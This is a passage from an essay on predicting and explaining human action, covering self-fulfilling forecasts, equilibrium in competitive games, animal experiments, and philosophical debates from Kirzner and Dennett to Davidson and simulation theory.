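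A correct forecast exists even if the reaction is not a straight line, as long as it has no jumps. On a graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 100, the forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal. The result cannot be below the forecast at the left edge, where the forecast is 0, or above it at the right edge, where the forecast is 100. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several quantities at once.

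The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but finding it takes a great deal of knowledge. Palacio-Vera stresses that the forecaster must know the whole reaction, including how much people believe her. If the voters move only halfway from 48 towards the published figure, the correct forecast is 57.6, not 56. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. Philosophers have also attacked Simon's use of the theorem, for instance in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*. Another objection is that votes come in whole numbers, so the curve really consists of tiny steps, but in an electorate of a million a forecast can still be right to within a fraction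 of a per cent.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* raises the problem that a forecaster who knows the correct figure may score better by publishing a different one. Suppose the chance that a bank will fail is 20 per cent plus six tenths of whatever chance an analyst announces. If she announces 50 per cent, she is right. If she announces certain failure, she is wrong, because the true chance rises to only 80 per cent. But suppose her employer penalises her by the square of her error, counting a failure as 1 and a survival as 0. Her average penalty is then 0.25 if she announces 50 per cent and only 0.2 if she announces certain failure, because the second announcement makes the outcome easier to predict.

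Whether a correct forecast can exist also depends on how people react to each other. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast can exist even when no correct private one does, since announcing a bank run, for example, can be enough to cause it.

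Friday is a hermit with only two moves. If someone announces that he will choose left, he expects Crusoe to choose left and therefore chooses right. If the announcement is "right", he chooses left. The steps that hardly mattered in the election are as large as possible here, and no announcement of a single move comes true. An announcement of a probability can come true, because Friday's reaction jumps at exactly one in five. At that probability both men are indifferent between their moves, so Friday may as well do what the forecast says. The equilibrium is therefore the fixed point of this game, the only forecast about both players that neither has a reason to falsify after hearing it. Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* describes a learning process that uses this connection. An algorithm makes public predictions whose probabilities roughly match the observed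 frequencies, and each player chooses the best action given the prediction. Over time, the frequencies of their joint play approach mixtures of Nash equilibria.

### Is the opponent one more uncertain quantity?

Crusoe still does not know what to expect of Friday tonight. In 1982, Kadane and Larkey proposed in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that a player should treat the opponent's move like any other uncertain event. He forms a probability from whatever evidence he has, then chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. If Crusoe thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Friday will choose left, he expects 1.2 coconuts from left and 0.7 from right, so he should choose left and has no need to mix. In their view, people searching for "solutions" to games often confuse how players ought to play with how they do play. The number of players matters less than in the standard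 theory, and whether they play once or many times matters more, which makes sense if a player relies mainly on evidence about his opponent.

John Harsanyi, a leading game theorist, objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this ignores the important fact that the players are rational and expect each other to be. If Crusoe holds that 30 per cent estimate, Friday can work out that Crusoe will choose left. Friday will then choose right, so Crusoe's estimate was poor. Harsanyi added that even when the players are not fully rational, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

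It is an empirical question whether an opponent is rational and whether he thinks you are, as Levi (1998) put it in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* when discussing Kadane and Larkey's position. The answer can matter a great deal in Morton's game, where a one-in-25 chance of a mistake was enough to reverse the best choice. Kadane and Larkey also pointed out that players can be rational in their sense without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

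In the shell game, even if both players are completely confident that the other is rational, very little is ruled out. Crusoe can reasonably choose left if he expects Friday to choose left. Friday might do so because he expects Crusoe to choose right, which Crusoe might do because he expects Friday to choose right, which Friday might do because he expects Crusoe to choose left. The chain returns to its start, and each choice in it is a rational response to the choice the player expects. The players' expectations must also be correct to yield the figure of one in five. Spohn found a similar gap in the usual argument for equilibrium. If a theory that both players can read names one right choice for each, those choices must form an equilibrium, because otherwise one player would gain by ignoring the theory. But the argument does not prove that each player has only one right choice. A later paper,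 *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players*, argues that common belief in rationality is equivalent to equilibrium play in formal models of players with beliefs about each other, but that the prior beliefs in these models are mathematical artefacts that no player holds. If so, the models describe players already committed to equilibrium.

Morton rejects Kadane and Larkey's starting point as well. He argues that while both players are still deliberating, they have no stable probabilities on which to base a choice, because each man's expectations change as he thinks about what the other expects. His expectations settle only when he decides. Part of the difficulty is that a person who is still deliberating does not yet know what he will choose. This argument fits two strangers facing a single decision better than it fits a long series. After two hundred rounds, Crusoe can rely on the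 frequency of Friday's past choices, and he can revise it if Friday changes his play.

Kadane and Larkey give better advice for a player who has a record to consult, while Harsanyi's assumption is most useful without one. Both kinds of advice are about forecasting, so a player who follows either is still taking the predictive stance.

### Chimpanzees, pigeons and people

In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) found that chimpanzees came closer to equilibrium play than people did. This suggests that equilibrium play doesn't require players to reason about each other's reasoning, since people ought to be better at that than other animals. The researchers tested six chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, pairing three mothers with their offspring. Each animal chose between a left and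 a right square on its own touch screen. When both had chosen, the winner received cubes of apple and each saw what the other had picked. Nobody could tell the chimpanzees what their opponents stood to win, so they had to learn from the results.

The pairs played three games in which only the matcher's payoffs differed. In equilibrium, the matcher should choose right half the time in all three, while the mismatcher should choose right 50, 75 and 80 per cent of the time. The third game had the same equilibrium as the one with the shells. The matchers chose right close to half the time on average. The mismatchers chose right 50, 73 and 79 per cent of the time, even though their own payoffs were the same in every game.

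Two groups of people played the third game. Martin and colleagues had sixteen Japanese students play 200 rounds in each role on the touch screens and paid them one yen per win. In the Guinean village of Bossou, twelve men played 100 rounds by placing bottle caps upright or upside down. Their average winnings were enough to buy four loaves of bread. The people's choice rates were on average about 13 percentage points from equilibrium, compared with about 2 for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees played many more rounds, but the difference remained when the researchers counted only the chimpanzees' first 400.

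The comparison has weaknesses. It used only six chimpanzees, which were related and had taken part in laboratory studies before, and the people had to play without talking, which they were not used to. The villagers played for much higher stakes than the students and did about as badly, so low stakes do not explain the students' results. The researchers tentatively suggested that chimpanzees may have kept a skill at tracking opponents that humans partly lost as language evolved.

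Their own analysis shows that the skill might take little reasoning. They fitted a learning model called fictitious play, in which a player keeps a running estimate of how often the opponent chooses a given side and corrects it after each round by a fraction of the error. Suppose Crusoe puts the chance that Friday will choose left at 0.20 and corrects a tenth of the error each time. If Friday chooses left, the estimate rises to 0.28, and if he chooses right, it falls to 0.18. The chimpanzees, who played closer to equilibrium than the people did, had higher estimated learning rates, and the model predicted their choices better. This analysis left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which an animal strongly favoured one side of the screen.

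Fictitious play at least includes an estimate of what the opponent will do, but pigeons may reach equilibrium without one. In *Like chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), pigeons (Columba livia domestica) match and Nash equilibrate*, Hachiga, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) gave pairs of pigeons the same games, and the birds also reached equilibrium. Their choices followed the matching law, familiar from experiments with a single animal, under which animals divide their choices between two options in the same proportion as the rewards they get from each. A simple model that produces this behaviour also reached equilibrium in simulation.

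If a player's choices and rewards divide in the same proportion, each option yields the same reward per choice. For Crusoe, this means that 4*q* equals 1 − *q*, and for Friday, that 1 − *p* equals *p*. These are the same equations that gave the equilibrium. Two animals that keep using both options and match their choices to their rewards will therefore play as perfect strategists would, even if each treats the other as a food dispenser whose behaviour changes. Hachiga and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees probably have no advantage in these games over most other animals.

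People often do more than learn from rewards. Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, had people play a repeated competitive game and compared several models of how they learned. Plain reward learning was the best fit for fewer than one in ten players. The best fit for most was a model in which players also estimate how their own past choices will change what the opponent does next. Players who learned this way came closer to equilibrium, but only in the role where the option they should choose least often carried the largest prize. Reasoning about the other player can therefore lead to equilibrium, but an observer who sees only how often each option was chosen cannot tell whether it did.

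Comparisons across other games suggest the same conclusion. In *Comparative economics*, Brosnan and Wilson (2023) reviewed experiments in which several primates played the same simple games without instructions. In the Assurance game, two players get four rewards each if both choose "stag", a player who chooses "hare" always gets one, and a player who chooses stag alone gets nothing. Capuchin monkeys settled on stag only when they could see their partner's choice, whereas rhesus monkeys coordinated on it either way. The researchers then paired rhesus monkeys and people with simulated partners that chose stag at various rates. People roughly matched the partner's rate, while the monkeys nearly always chose stag, so the monkeys had probably just come to prefer it. That preference can earn more rewards than matching does. Against a partner who chooses stag half the time, always choosing stag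 averages two rewards, while matching averages one and a half.

People did better in the Hawk–Dove game, in which a hawk who meets a dove gets four rewards and the dove gets one, two doves get two each, and two hawks get nothing. When monkeys found an equilibrium, one animal usually played hawk and the other dove. Many human pairs took turns, although they could not speak to each other, and averaged 2.5 rewards each. Taking turns looks like better evidence that players understand each other's position, because each has to accept a poor round, expecting the other to do the same next time. But Brosnan and Wilson caution that researchers can only infer understanding from behaviour, especially in animals, which they cannot ask about their decisions.

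Talking helped people most in the Assurance game. When they had to discover the payoffs, more pairs settled on hare than on stag, and the hare pairs never found out that choosing stag together would give them four each. In the computerised version, the pairs who talked about the game found stag, and those who did not generally stayed with hare. One player can propose that they both try the other option, and if his partner agrees, neither has to guess. Talking doesn't help in the shell game, because if Friday announces that he will choose left, he has no reason to tell the truth and Crusoe has no reason to believe him.

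Reciprocity therefore makes prediction harder but not impossible. Two players cannot each foresee the other's every move and act on it, and some forecasts fail once the people they describe have heard them. A third person who watches Crusoe and Friday and keeps his forecasts to himself faces neither difficulty. He may still find the exceptions in their play hard to predict, as anyone would with rolls of dice. Even with a perfect record of their play, he could not tell whether either man had ever thought about the other's reasons, since two pigeons could have produced the same frequencies.

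## Whether an observer who predicts every movement misses anything

Boettke, in *Israel M. Kirzner*, uses the example of a postman to explain why economists of the Austrian school, who start from people's purposes and plans, distrust the methods of natural science in their own field. Someone watches in secret, as the bystander watched Crusoe and Friday, while a man in a blue suit goes from house to house every afternoon at half past three and puts pieces of paper into boxes. The watcher can predict that the man will do the same tomorrow, and will probably be right. He has a tested law, but he has not learned that the man is a postman delivering mail.

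His law is also a poor one, because it will fail on public holidays and does not explain why one box gets three papers and the next gets none. A more patient watcher would notice that the marks on each paper match the marks on a house. He could then predict which paper will go into which box without knowing what an address is. But if a letter for number 14 ends up at number 16, he can only record an exception to his law, whereas the woman at number 16 knows that the postman has made a mistake.

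In *On the Method of Austrian Economics*, Kirzner imagines a doctoral student on Mars who studies a street on Earth through a telescope. The student sees a row of large boxes and a smaller box that moves past them at 7:30 every morning. The smaller box stops at one of the large boxes, takes in a body that has come out, and moves on. Some mornings it leaves before the body gets there, and on others the body moves unusually fast and arrives just in time. Kirzner allows that the student may learn to predict exactly when each will happen. He still thinks the student's theory gives "a truncated picture of the real world", because it leaves out that someone is trying to catch a bus to get to work on time.

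The argument would hold even if people were predictable. Austrian economists usually believe that people act for purposes and that nobody can forecast what they will want or learn. Kirzner thinks we know the first by introspection, while the second rests on observing other people and could be false. The second belief is also hard to reconcile with the claim that markets tend towards equilibrium, which assumes that people learn from their mistakes in a fairly regular way. Kirzner says that even if laws connected everything observable about people, a science that reported only those laws would be incomplete, because purposes are part of reality too. He borrows this point from the economist Frank Knight, who said that economics would mean as little to someone who denied that people have interests as colour does to a blind person.

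A defender of reduction can agree that the commuter has a purpose and still ask whether a full enough account of her movements already includes that purpose. Kirzner cannot answer this because he does not say what it is to have a purpose. Oliva Córdoba (2024), in *On the philosophy and logic of human action*, makes a similar complaint about Kirzner's later work and turns to the philosophy of action for the missing analysis.

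### Brokers as particles

Dennett also imagines Martians, an idea he credits to an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. These Martians are such good physicists that they can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance by calculating the motions of the particles on Wall Street, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. If they can predict what we do without attributing beliefs and desires to us, perhaps we have beliefs and desires only relative to observers who are worse at physics.

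Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. The market would have gone on in much the same way if he had placed the order with different movements, or if a colleague had placed it for him. Dennett argues that an observer who does not see this has missed a real pattern, like someone who studies an engine without realising that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs.

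When Dennett calls the pattern real, he means that it is useful for generalising and predicting. In *Real Patterns*, he contrasts a centre of gravity with his own "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. The two are equally abstract, but physicists have a use only for the centre of gravity.

People can order shares in many ways, but this does not prove that physics cannot describe what those ways have in common. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, calls a similar argument "fatuous", because the things that fall under any description differ in endless ways. A body can acquire a positive charge in endless ways, and doing so is still a physical event. The Martians could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his other hand. After enough of these calculations, they could list the movements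 that have about the same effect on the market.

But they would have no reason to group these movements together before doing the calculations. Dennett shows the advantage of having such a reason with a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Mrs Gardner learns by telephone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy some wine. From her half of the conversation, the Earthling predicts that a car will arrive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating many other events, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Earthling's prediction would still have been right if Mr Gardner had taken another road.

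The Martians therefore miss a pattern that itself supports forecasts. This is a good objection to the view that a list of predicted movements is a complete account of Wall Street, but not to the intentional stance, because the Earthling uses that stance to make his forecast. If Kirzner's student took the intentional stance towards the commuter, he would likewise identify the purpose he had missed.

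### Hempel's laws and Dray's reply

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that we explain actions as we explain other events, by showing that they fall under general laws. Davidson discusses the version Hempel gave in a 1961 lecture called "Rational Action". Applied to Anna, who left the Thursday meeting to collect her son, it has four steps:

1. Anna wanted to reach the school by four and believed that she had to leave at twenty to.
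2. She was a rational agent at the time.
3. Rational agents with such aims and beliefs will, at least very probably, leave.
4. So Anna left.

The third step is the law. Anyone who knew the first three steps at half past three could have predicted the fourth, so a complete explanation in this form could also have been used as a forecast.

William Dray had already denied that historians need such laws in his 1957 book *Laws and Explanation in History*. In his view, historians explain an action by reconstructing the agent's reasoning until they can see that her action was appropriate, given her aims and her situation as she understood it. Such an explanation relies on a principle about what to do in a situation of that kind, rather than a generalisation about what people actually do. If another parent in Anna's position stays in his seat, he is a counterexample to a law about what parents do,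 but not to Dray's principle, because perhaps he should have gone.

Hempel answered that if an action was appropriate, we have reason to think it would have been rational, but no reason to think it happened. People often don't do what is appropriate. This is a serious objection to Dray's account as an explanation of why Anna left, and it is why Hempel added the step that she was rational.

Davidson argues that the added step does not give Hempel the law he needs. If "rational" describes a character trait that people have to varying degrees and sometimes lose, it is not part of every reason explanation, since people have reasons for even their most foolish actions. If it means only that Anna was disposed to act on these beliefs and desires at that moment, the law will hold whatever she does, because if she had stayed, we would say that she was not rational in this sense. A simpler law, that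 people do whatever they believe will get them what they want, can be tested but is plainly false. Davidson's example is that people commit adultery less often than they want to.

A more exact theory of rational choice also assumes some rationality before it measures anything. Suppose a man has a ticket that pays ten dollars if a coin lands heads, and he would sell it for four dollars but no less. Perhaps he values money in proportion to its amount and thinks the chance of heads is 40 per cent. Or perhaps he thinks the chance is 50 per cent and values four dollars half as much as ten. Davidson noticed that psychologists had used such wagers to measure people's values by assuming that people knew the odds, and to measure their estimates of the odds by assuming how they valued money. Frank Ramsey had shown in 1926 how to measure both at once, but his method works only for someone whose preferences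 are already rationally consistent.

Dray's view is therefore a better account of what we understand about Anna than of what made her leave. A law that nine parents in ten leave early would not show what reasons there were for her to leave. But Dray has not shown that a forecaster must miss those reasons. A forecaster who takes the intentional stance asks Dray's question in order to make his prediction, because he expects Anna to do what would seem appropriate to her.

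### The reason someone has but does not act on

Anna had two reasons to leave, her son and the dull agenda, but she left because of her son. In a simpler case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, believes he can get both at Gus the barber's, and goes there for the haircut.

Davidson used this possibility in 1963 to argue that reasons are causes. He describes a reason as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude and belief show what appealed to the agent about the action. But a person can have both, and perform the action, without having acted for that reason. We therefore need to know what makes it true that Larry went *because* he wanted a haircut. Davidson answers that this desire, with the accompanying belief, caused him to go, while his desire for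 cream soda did not. He also thought that people can be wrong about which of their reasons they acted on. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and be mistaken about which motive made him do it.

This argument refutes the idea that showing an agent had a good reason for an action is enough to explain it. It does not prove that only causes can complete the explanation, and Davidson presented his causal answer as the best one available until someone offered an alternative. According to *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, his answer works only if some reasons motivate more strongly than others, a claim that philosophers who deny that reasons are causes can also accept.

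Others have replied that we can identify the real reason by asking what the agent would have done if things had been different. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, she ate it for her health. The test works for Mary but can fail for Anna. Suppose that if her son had been staying with his grandparents that day, she would still have left at the same minute because the agenda was dull. The test would then suggest that her son had nothing to do with her leaving, even though he was her actual reason. Theories that define causes by what would have happened without them have the same difficulty, so Anna's case does not settle the matter in Davidson's favour.

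His conclusion helps the forecaster in one way, because if reasons are causes, evidence such as Anna's attendance in the school holidays can show which reason caused her to act. But it does not follow that there are laws about reasons.

### Causes without strict laws

We often know that one thing caused another without knowing a law that covers them. Davidson saw a rock break a window, so he is certain that it did, although he could not say which blows will break which windows. There may still be a precise law, stated in terms of other quantities. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13, and Davidson thinks it only slightly less ridiculous to look for one connecting hurricanes with catastrophes.

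Davidson, in *Mental Events*, applies this to the mind. He starts from three principles that seem to conflict:

- Mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones.
- Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
- No strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains how Davidson reconciles the principles. The second principle requires a strict law but does not specify its vocabulary. If Anna's decision caused her to stand up, a strict law covers the two events under some description, presumably a physical one. So the decision must have a physical description, and Davidson concludes that it is a physical event. But no strict law connects decisions, described as decisions, with brain states or movements.

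His case for the third principle rests on how we find out what people think. Suppose we try to define believing that there is life on Mars as answering "yes" when someone asks whether there is. The definition works only if the man understands English, wants to answer truthfully and has heard the question correctly. Each time we add one of these conditions, we mention another mental state and need further conditions for that one. A man who calls something a shooting star may think that it is a small, cold star, or may simply use the word "star" for meteors. We can decide only by considering what else he says and does, and by assuming that he is fairly consistent and shares many of our beliefs. (Philosophers disagree about whether we do this by applying a theory or by imagining ourselves in his place.)

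Even if we knew all the physics, we would still have to interpret people. Davidson imagines an artificial man called Art, whose makers can predict every movement of his body. They know which sights will make him say "That's a whale". To find out whether he means what we mean by "whale", they must also know what he would say if he learned that the creature was not a mammal, and what he means by "mammal". They have to interpret him as they would anyone else. Art's thoughts still depend on his physical state, since he could not have thought differently without some physical difference. But no physical description picks out, as a matter of law, everyone who believes he is looking at a whale.

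This is the best argument that laws are unavailable, but it rules out only strict laws. Davidson accepts rough generalisations about people, such as that a burned child avoids the flame, and these are enough for a forecaster who is content to be right four times in five. Weather forecasters have no strict laws about cool, cloudy days either, so a lack of strict laws does not by itself distinguish people from the weather. Davidson distinguishes them by why strict laws are lacking. We have to treat people as largely rational to say what they believe at all, but we don't have to assume rationality to describe the weather.

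If Davidson is right, the more ambitious reduction fails, since no laws would let the Martians derive the broker's beliefs from their physics. The other reduction survives, because a forecaster who takes the intentional stance interprets people by the standards of consistency and rationality that Davidson describes.

### Rules and practices

Peter Winch, a follower of Wittgenstein, argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that an outside observer cannot even identify what people are doing. As the Mises Institute's *Winch Way Forward?* explains, he started from the question of what makes two things the same. Suppose someone points at a mountain, says "Everest", and decides to use the word only for that mountain. The decision is useful only if something determines what counts as keeping to it. Winch held that this requires a public language, which belongs to a shared practice. A rule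 that only one person could check would not distinguish using the word correctly from seeming to.

The postman's watcher puts every "paper into a box" in one class. The people on the street distinguish a letter from an advertising leaflet, and for them the postman delivers a letter equally well by handing it to someone at the gate. The practice of sending mail determines which of his movements count as doing the same thing. It also explains why the letter at number 16 is a mistake, whereas the watcher could record only that it was unusual. A mistake can also be regular, as it would be if the postman misread the same street number every day.

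This shows that a law about movements is not yet a law about deliveries, but it leaves open whether there are laws about movements. The review for the Mises Institute asks why someone could not look for causal laws that bypass people's actions. Ludwig von Mises, the Austrian economist who taught Kirzner, said only that nobody has found such laws, and that science must treat mind and matter separately for the time being. Winch thought he had a stronger answer. He argued that natural science is a human practice, with its own rules for what counts as the same result, and so can never replace our understanding of practices. Scientists do have to understand one another, but they can rely on that understanding in the laboratory while studying the postman purely as a moving body.

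An observer can understand a practice without joining it. An anthropologist can learn which gestures count as an oath in a village without swearing one herself, and then predict who will keep his oath. Winch is right that she cannot work from movements alone, because she needs the villagers' concepts, but she can still use those concepts to make predictions.

Rules also leave open why someone acted. In an example of Melden's that Davidson discusses, a driver raises his arm as he approaches a turning. Under the rules of the road, doing so counts as signalling. But he may have raised his arm to wave to a friend, and the rules do not show which reason he acted on.

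### Goals

If laws and rules both leave something out, goals may explain actions in a different way. The philosopher Scott Sehon defends this view in *Teleological Realism* (2005), which Stoutland discusses at length in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*. For Sehon, we explain why Joan went to the kitchen by stating her goal, which was to have a glass of wine, rather than what caused her to move. Two principles govern such explanations. The first is that agents act in ways appropriate to their goals, given their circumstances and what they know. The second is that their goals are valuable from their own point of view. Sehon thinks that a cat's behaviour is rich enough to meet these conditions but a wasp's is not.

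He denies that goals are causes because he expects physiology to give a complete causal history of Joan's movements, from the stimulus to the steps she takes. Any further cause would have to be identical with something in that history, and he does not think beliefs and desires are brain states. He therefore has to accept as a brute fact that explaining people by their goals works so well.

Stoutland agrees that reason explanations do not reduce to physical science, but objects that people often give them without mentioning a goal. For example, he waves to a friend across the street because the friend waved first, and he swims in the morning because he enjoys it. He thinks Sehon confuses describing an action with explaining it, since saying that he meant to wave only describes what he was doing, and it is the friend's wave that explains why he did it.

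Stoutland also thinks that reasons can be causes without any law, which goes further than Davidson. Klaus gives money to a beggar because he takes her to be poor. Even if she is rich and only acting, her apparent need still led him to give. Stoutland follows Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that a cause can be enough to produce an effect on one occasion without producing it every time. Klaus might meet the same beggar in the same circumstances tomorrow and walk past. Readers who think that a cause must involve a regularity may ask why her apparent need counts as one. Stoutland answers that Klaus's giving arose from it and would not have happened otherwise. This answer faces the same problem as the asparagus test when Klaus has a second reason that would have led him to give anyway.

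If neuroscience can fully explain why Klaus's arm moved, his reason may seem to explain nothing more. Jaegwon Kim argued that one thing cannot have two complete and independent explanations. Stoutland replies that we always explain something under a description. Physics explains why an object fell from a window, but not why someone jumped. Likewise, neuroscience explains what Stoutland calls "colorless movements", and Klaus's reason explains why he gave money to a beggar.

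This reply shows that the two explanations are compatible, but not that neither reduces to the other. Temperature and molecular motion are also different descriptions, yet physicists derived one from the other. To prove irreducibility, Stoutland has to rely, as Davidson did, on the claim that we cannot say what someone thinks or does without standards of rationality. Sehon's two principles include such standards in the words "appropriate" and "of value". The case for irreducible goals is therefore only as strong as the case that no causal theory could replace those standards.

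### What a richer causal theory could recover

Kirzner's student could improve his theory a good deal without mentioning purposes. Suppose the commuter is 60 metres from the stop. If the bus will leave in 50 seconds, she walks at 1.2 metres a second. If it will leave in 20 seconds, she runs at 3 metres a second. If it will leave in 8 seconds, she can't reach the 7.5 metres a second she would need, so she slows down and misses the bus. His new law is that her speed equals the distance divided by the time remaining, unless the result exceeds some maximum.

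One morning the bus is five minutes late, and she runs anyway because she does not know it is late. The student has to replace the actual time remaining in his theory with the time remaining according to some state inside her, which changes when she looks at her watch. When the company moves the stop round the corner, she reads a notice and goes to the new one, so he has to add another state that keeps her heading for the bus wherever it stops. His theory now includes something very like a belief and something very like a desire. It also explains her behaviour on many different mornings in the same way, which is close to what the philosopher Jonathan Bennett required of a genuine explanation by goals.

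Causal theories of action have developed along similar lines. Some versions described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy require a desire to guide the movement and the movement to respond to new information. This excludes the climber whose grip fails from nerves, because he would not have moved his hands differently to get rid of the rope if it had turned out to be sticky. Davidson describes a harder case, in which a man stamps on the floor to break a pot. The stamping does nothing to the pot, but the noise makes a bystander swear, and the man, offended, swings round and knocks the pot over. His desire to break the pot has caused him to break it, but by accident. Requiring the action to follow his plan is a promising way to exclude this case, though no definition has won general agreement. The lack of a definition is weak evidence that purposes are beyond causal explanation, since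 few everyday concepts have one.

A causal theory of this kind could meet Kirzner's objection to a science that ignores the commuter's purpose, since the student has now found that purpose by making better predictions. It could also capture the pattern Dennett describes, because it groups together all the routes and speeds that would get her to the bus. Someone following Davidson would add that the student has been interpreting her, by assuming that she generally does what makes sense given what she knows, and that he could not have inferred her beliefs from her brain by a strict law. The student could accept this and still predict her movements.

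As with Anna and the vote, the student's forecasts would not settle whether the commuter is right to put her job before a quiet breakfast with her daughter.

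## Understanding another person by thinking through their situation

Philosophers use the word *simulation* for understanding another person by thinking through his situation oneself, rather than by applying a theory of minds. Kirzner's student needed many mornings at the telescope to work out why the commuter runs. Anyone who has run for a bus would have known at once, by thinking "it leaves in twenty seconds and I'm sixty metres away" and noticing what she would do next. If people understand each other this way, they may not need laws of behaviour to do it.

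### Two men who miss their flights

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1981) asked students about two travellers, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who share a limousine to the airport. They are booked on different flights due to leave at the same time, but a traffic jam holds them up and they arrive thirty minutes after the scheduled departure. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. When asked who was more upset, 96 per cent of the students chose Mr Tees.

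Mr Tees seems obviously the more upset, but it is hard to say what more he has to be upset about, since both men missed their flights and both expected to. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that each man imagines how he might have caught his plane, and that Mr Tees can imagine saving five minutes more easily than Mr Crane can imagine saving thirty.

That explains why Mr Tees would be upset, but not how the students knew he would be. In 1989 the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that they had imagined themselves in each man's place and found that Mr Tees's was worse. He thought it unlikely that they had consulted a law about how disappointment varies with the narrowness of a miss.

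This is plausible, but the figure of 96 per cent does not establish it. The students would have agreed just as much if they had all learned, from watching football or hearing their parents complain, that near misses hurt more. Kahneman and Tversky called the reaction a stereotype and wrote of an "emotional script", which sounds more like a stored generalisation than an act of imagination. The figure also measures only how far the students agreed, and since Kahneman and Tversky did not interview any real travellers, we cannot tell whether the students were right.

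### A stored theory or one's own reasoning

Paul Churchland and many other philosophers have held that we understand people by using a theory. On this view, we take facts about a person, apply a stored generalisation, and derive a prediction, much as in Hempel's account of why Anna left her meeting. For example, we use the fact that Mr Tees missed his plane by five minutes, and the generalisation that narrower misses upset people more, to predict that he will be more upset than Mr Crane.

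Few people can state many such generalisations. Goldman objected that philosophers who tried to state them had produced feeble results, that this is odd if we use the laws constantly, and that four-year-olds hardly seem able to learn them. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, replies that all three objections apply equally to grammar. Linguists also struggle to state the rules of a language, yet most accept that speakers, including small children, know those rules tacitly and use them to tell which sentences are correct.

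Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the simulation account in separate papers in 1986. Gordon's example is a man who wonders what he would do if he heard footsteps in the basement. He pretends that he hears them, keeps his real beliefs that nobody else should be at home and that burglars are dangerous, and makes a pretend decision. To predict what someone else would do, he does the same after allowing for the differences between them.

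The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes three stages in Goldman's version. First, I feed pretend beliefs and desires into my own decision-making, which runs "off-line", so I reach a decision without acting on it. Next, I notice the resulting state. Finally, I ascribe that state to the other person. I don't need to know how my decision-making works, as long as the other person's works in the same way and I have started from the right beliefs and desires. Engineers can likewise predict how an aeroplane will behave in a storm either by calculating it from aerodynamics or by building a model and testing it.

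Gordon thinks that Goldman's second stage is unnecessary. On his account, I imagine being Mr Tees, with Mr Tees's plans and temper, and then think about the airport rather than my own mind. To find out whether Mr Tees believes that the next flight is full, I ask, as Mr Tees, whether it is full. I have to imagine being him, not just being myself in his situation. If he was dreading the meeting he was travelling to, I might be furious in his place while he is secretly relieved.

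Dennett objected that simulation needs a theory. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine happening to me depends on what I know about bridges, and he saw no reason why pretending to have your beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman answered that I have to calculate what a bridge would do because I am not one, but I can reason from your beliefs with the same mind I use to reason from mine.

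### Knowing which thoughts are relevant

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, doubts that we can settle the dispute by looking for a theory in the brain. Suppose I could experiment on my own heart without disturbing my circulation. If you climbed three flights of stairs, I could predict your heart rate by giving my heart the matching inputs and reading off the result, say 120 beats a minute. The parts of my heart would play the same role as the statements in a good theory of hearts, because changing any part would alter a whole group of my predictions. By the usual definition of tacit knowledge, I would therefore have a theory of the heart just because I have a heart I can experiment on. A mind that I can use to predict other minds would be a theory of minds in the same trivial sense.

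Heal asks whether a person could be good at thinking about other people's thoughts without being able to think about the subjects of those thoughts. Knowing about bank rates does not help anyone look after a baby, and if we understood people through a separate theory of minds, it would not help us follow a banker's thoughts about bank rates either. Heal holds that it does help, and that in ordinary life we can hardly understand other people's thoughts without some knowledge of the subject.

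Her main reason concerns relevance. Suppose Anna hears during the Thursday meeting that a pipe has burst at her son's school. Her colleague expects her to check her phone and wonder whether the children have gone home early. He does not expect her to think about the price of copper, although pipes are often made of it. If he remembers that her son is in the school's other building, across the road from the burst pipe, he will expect her to calm down once she remembers this too.

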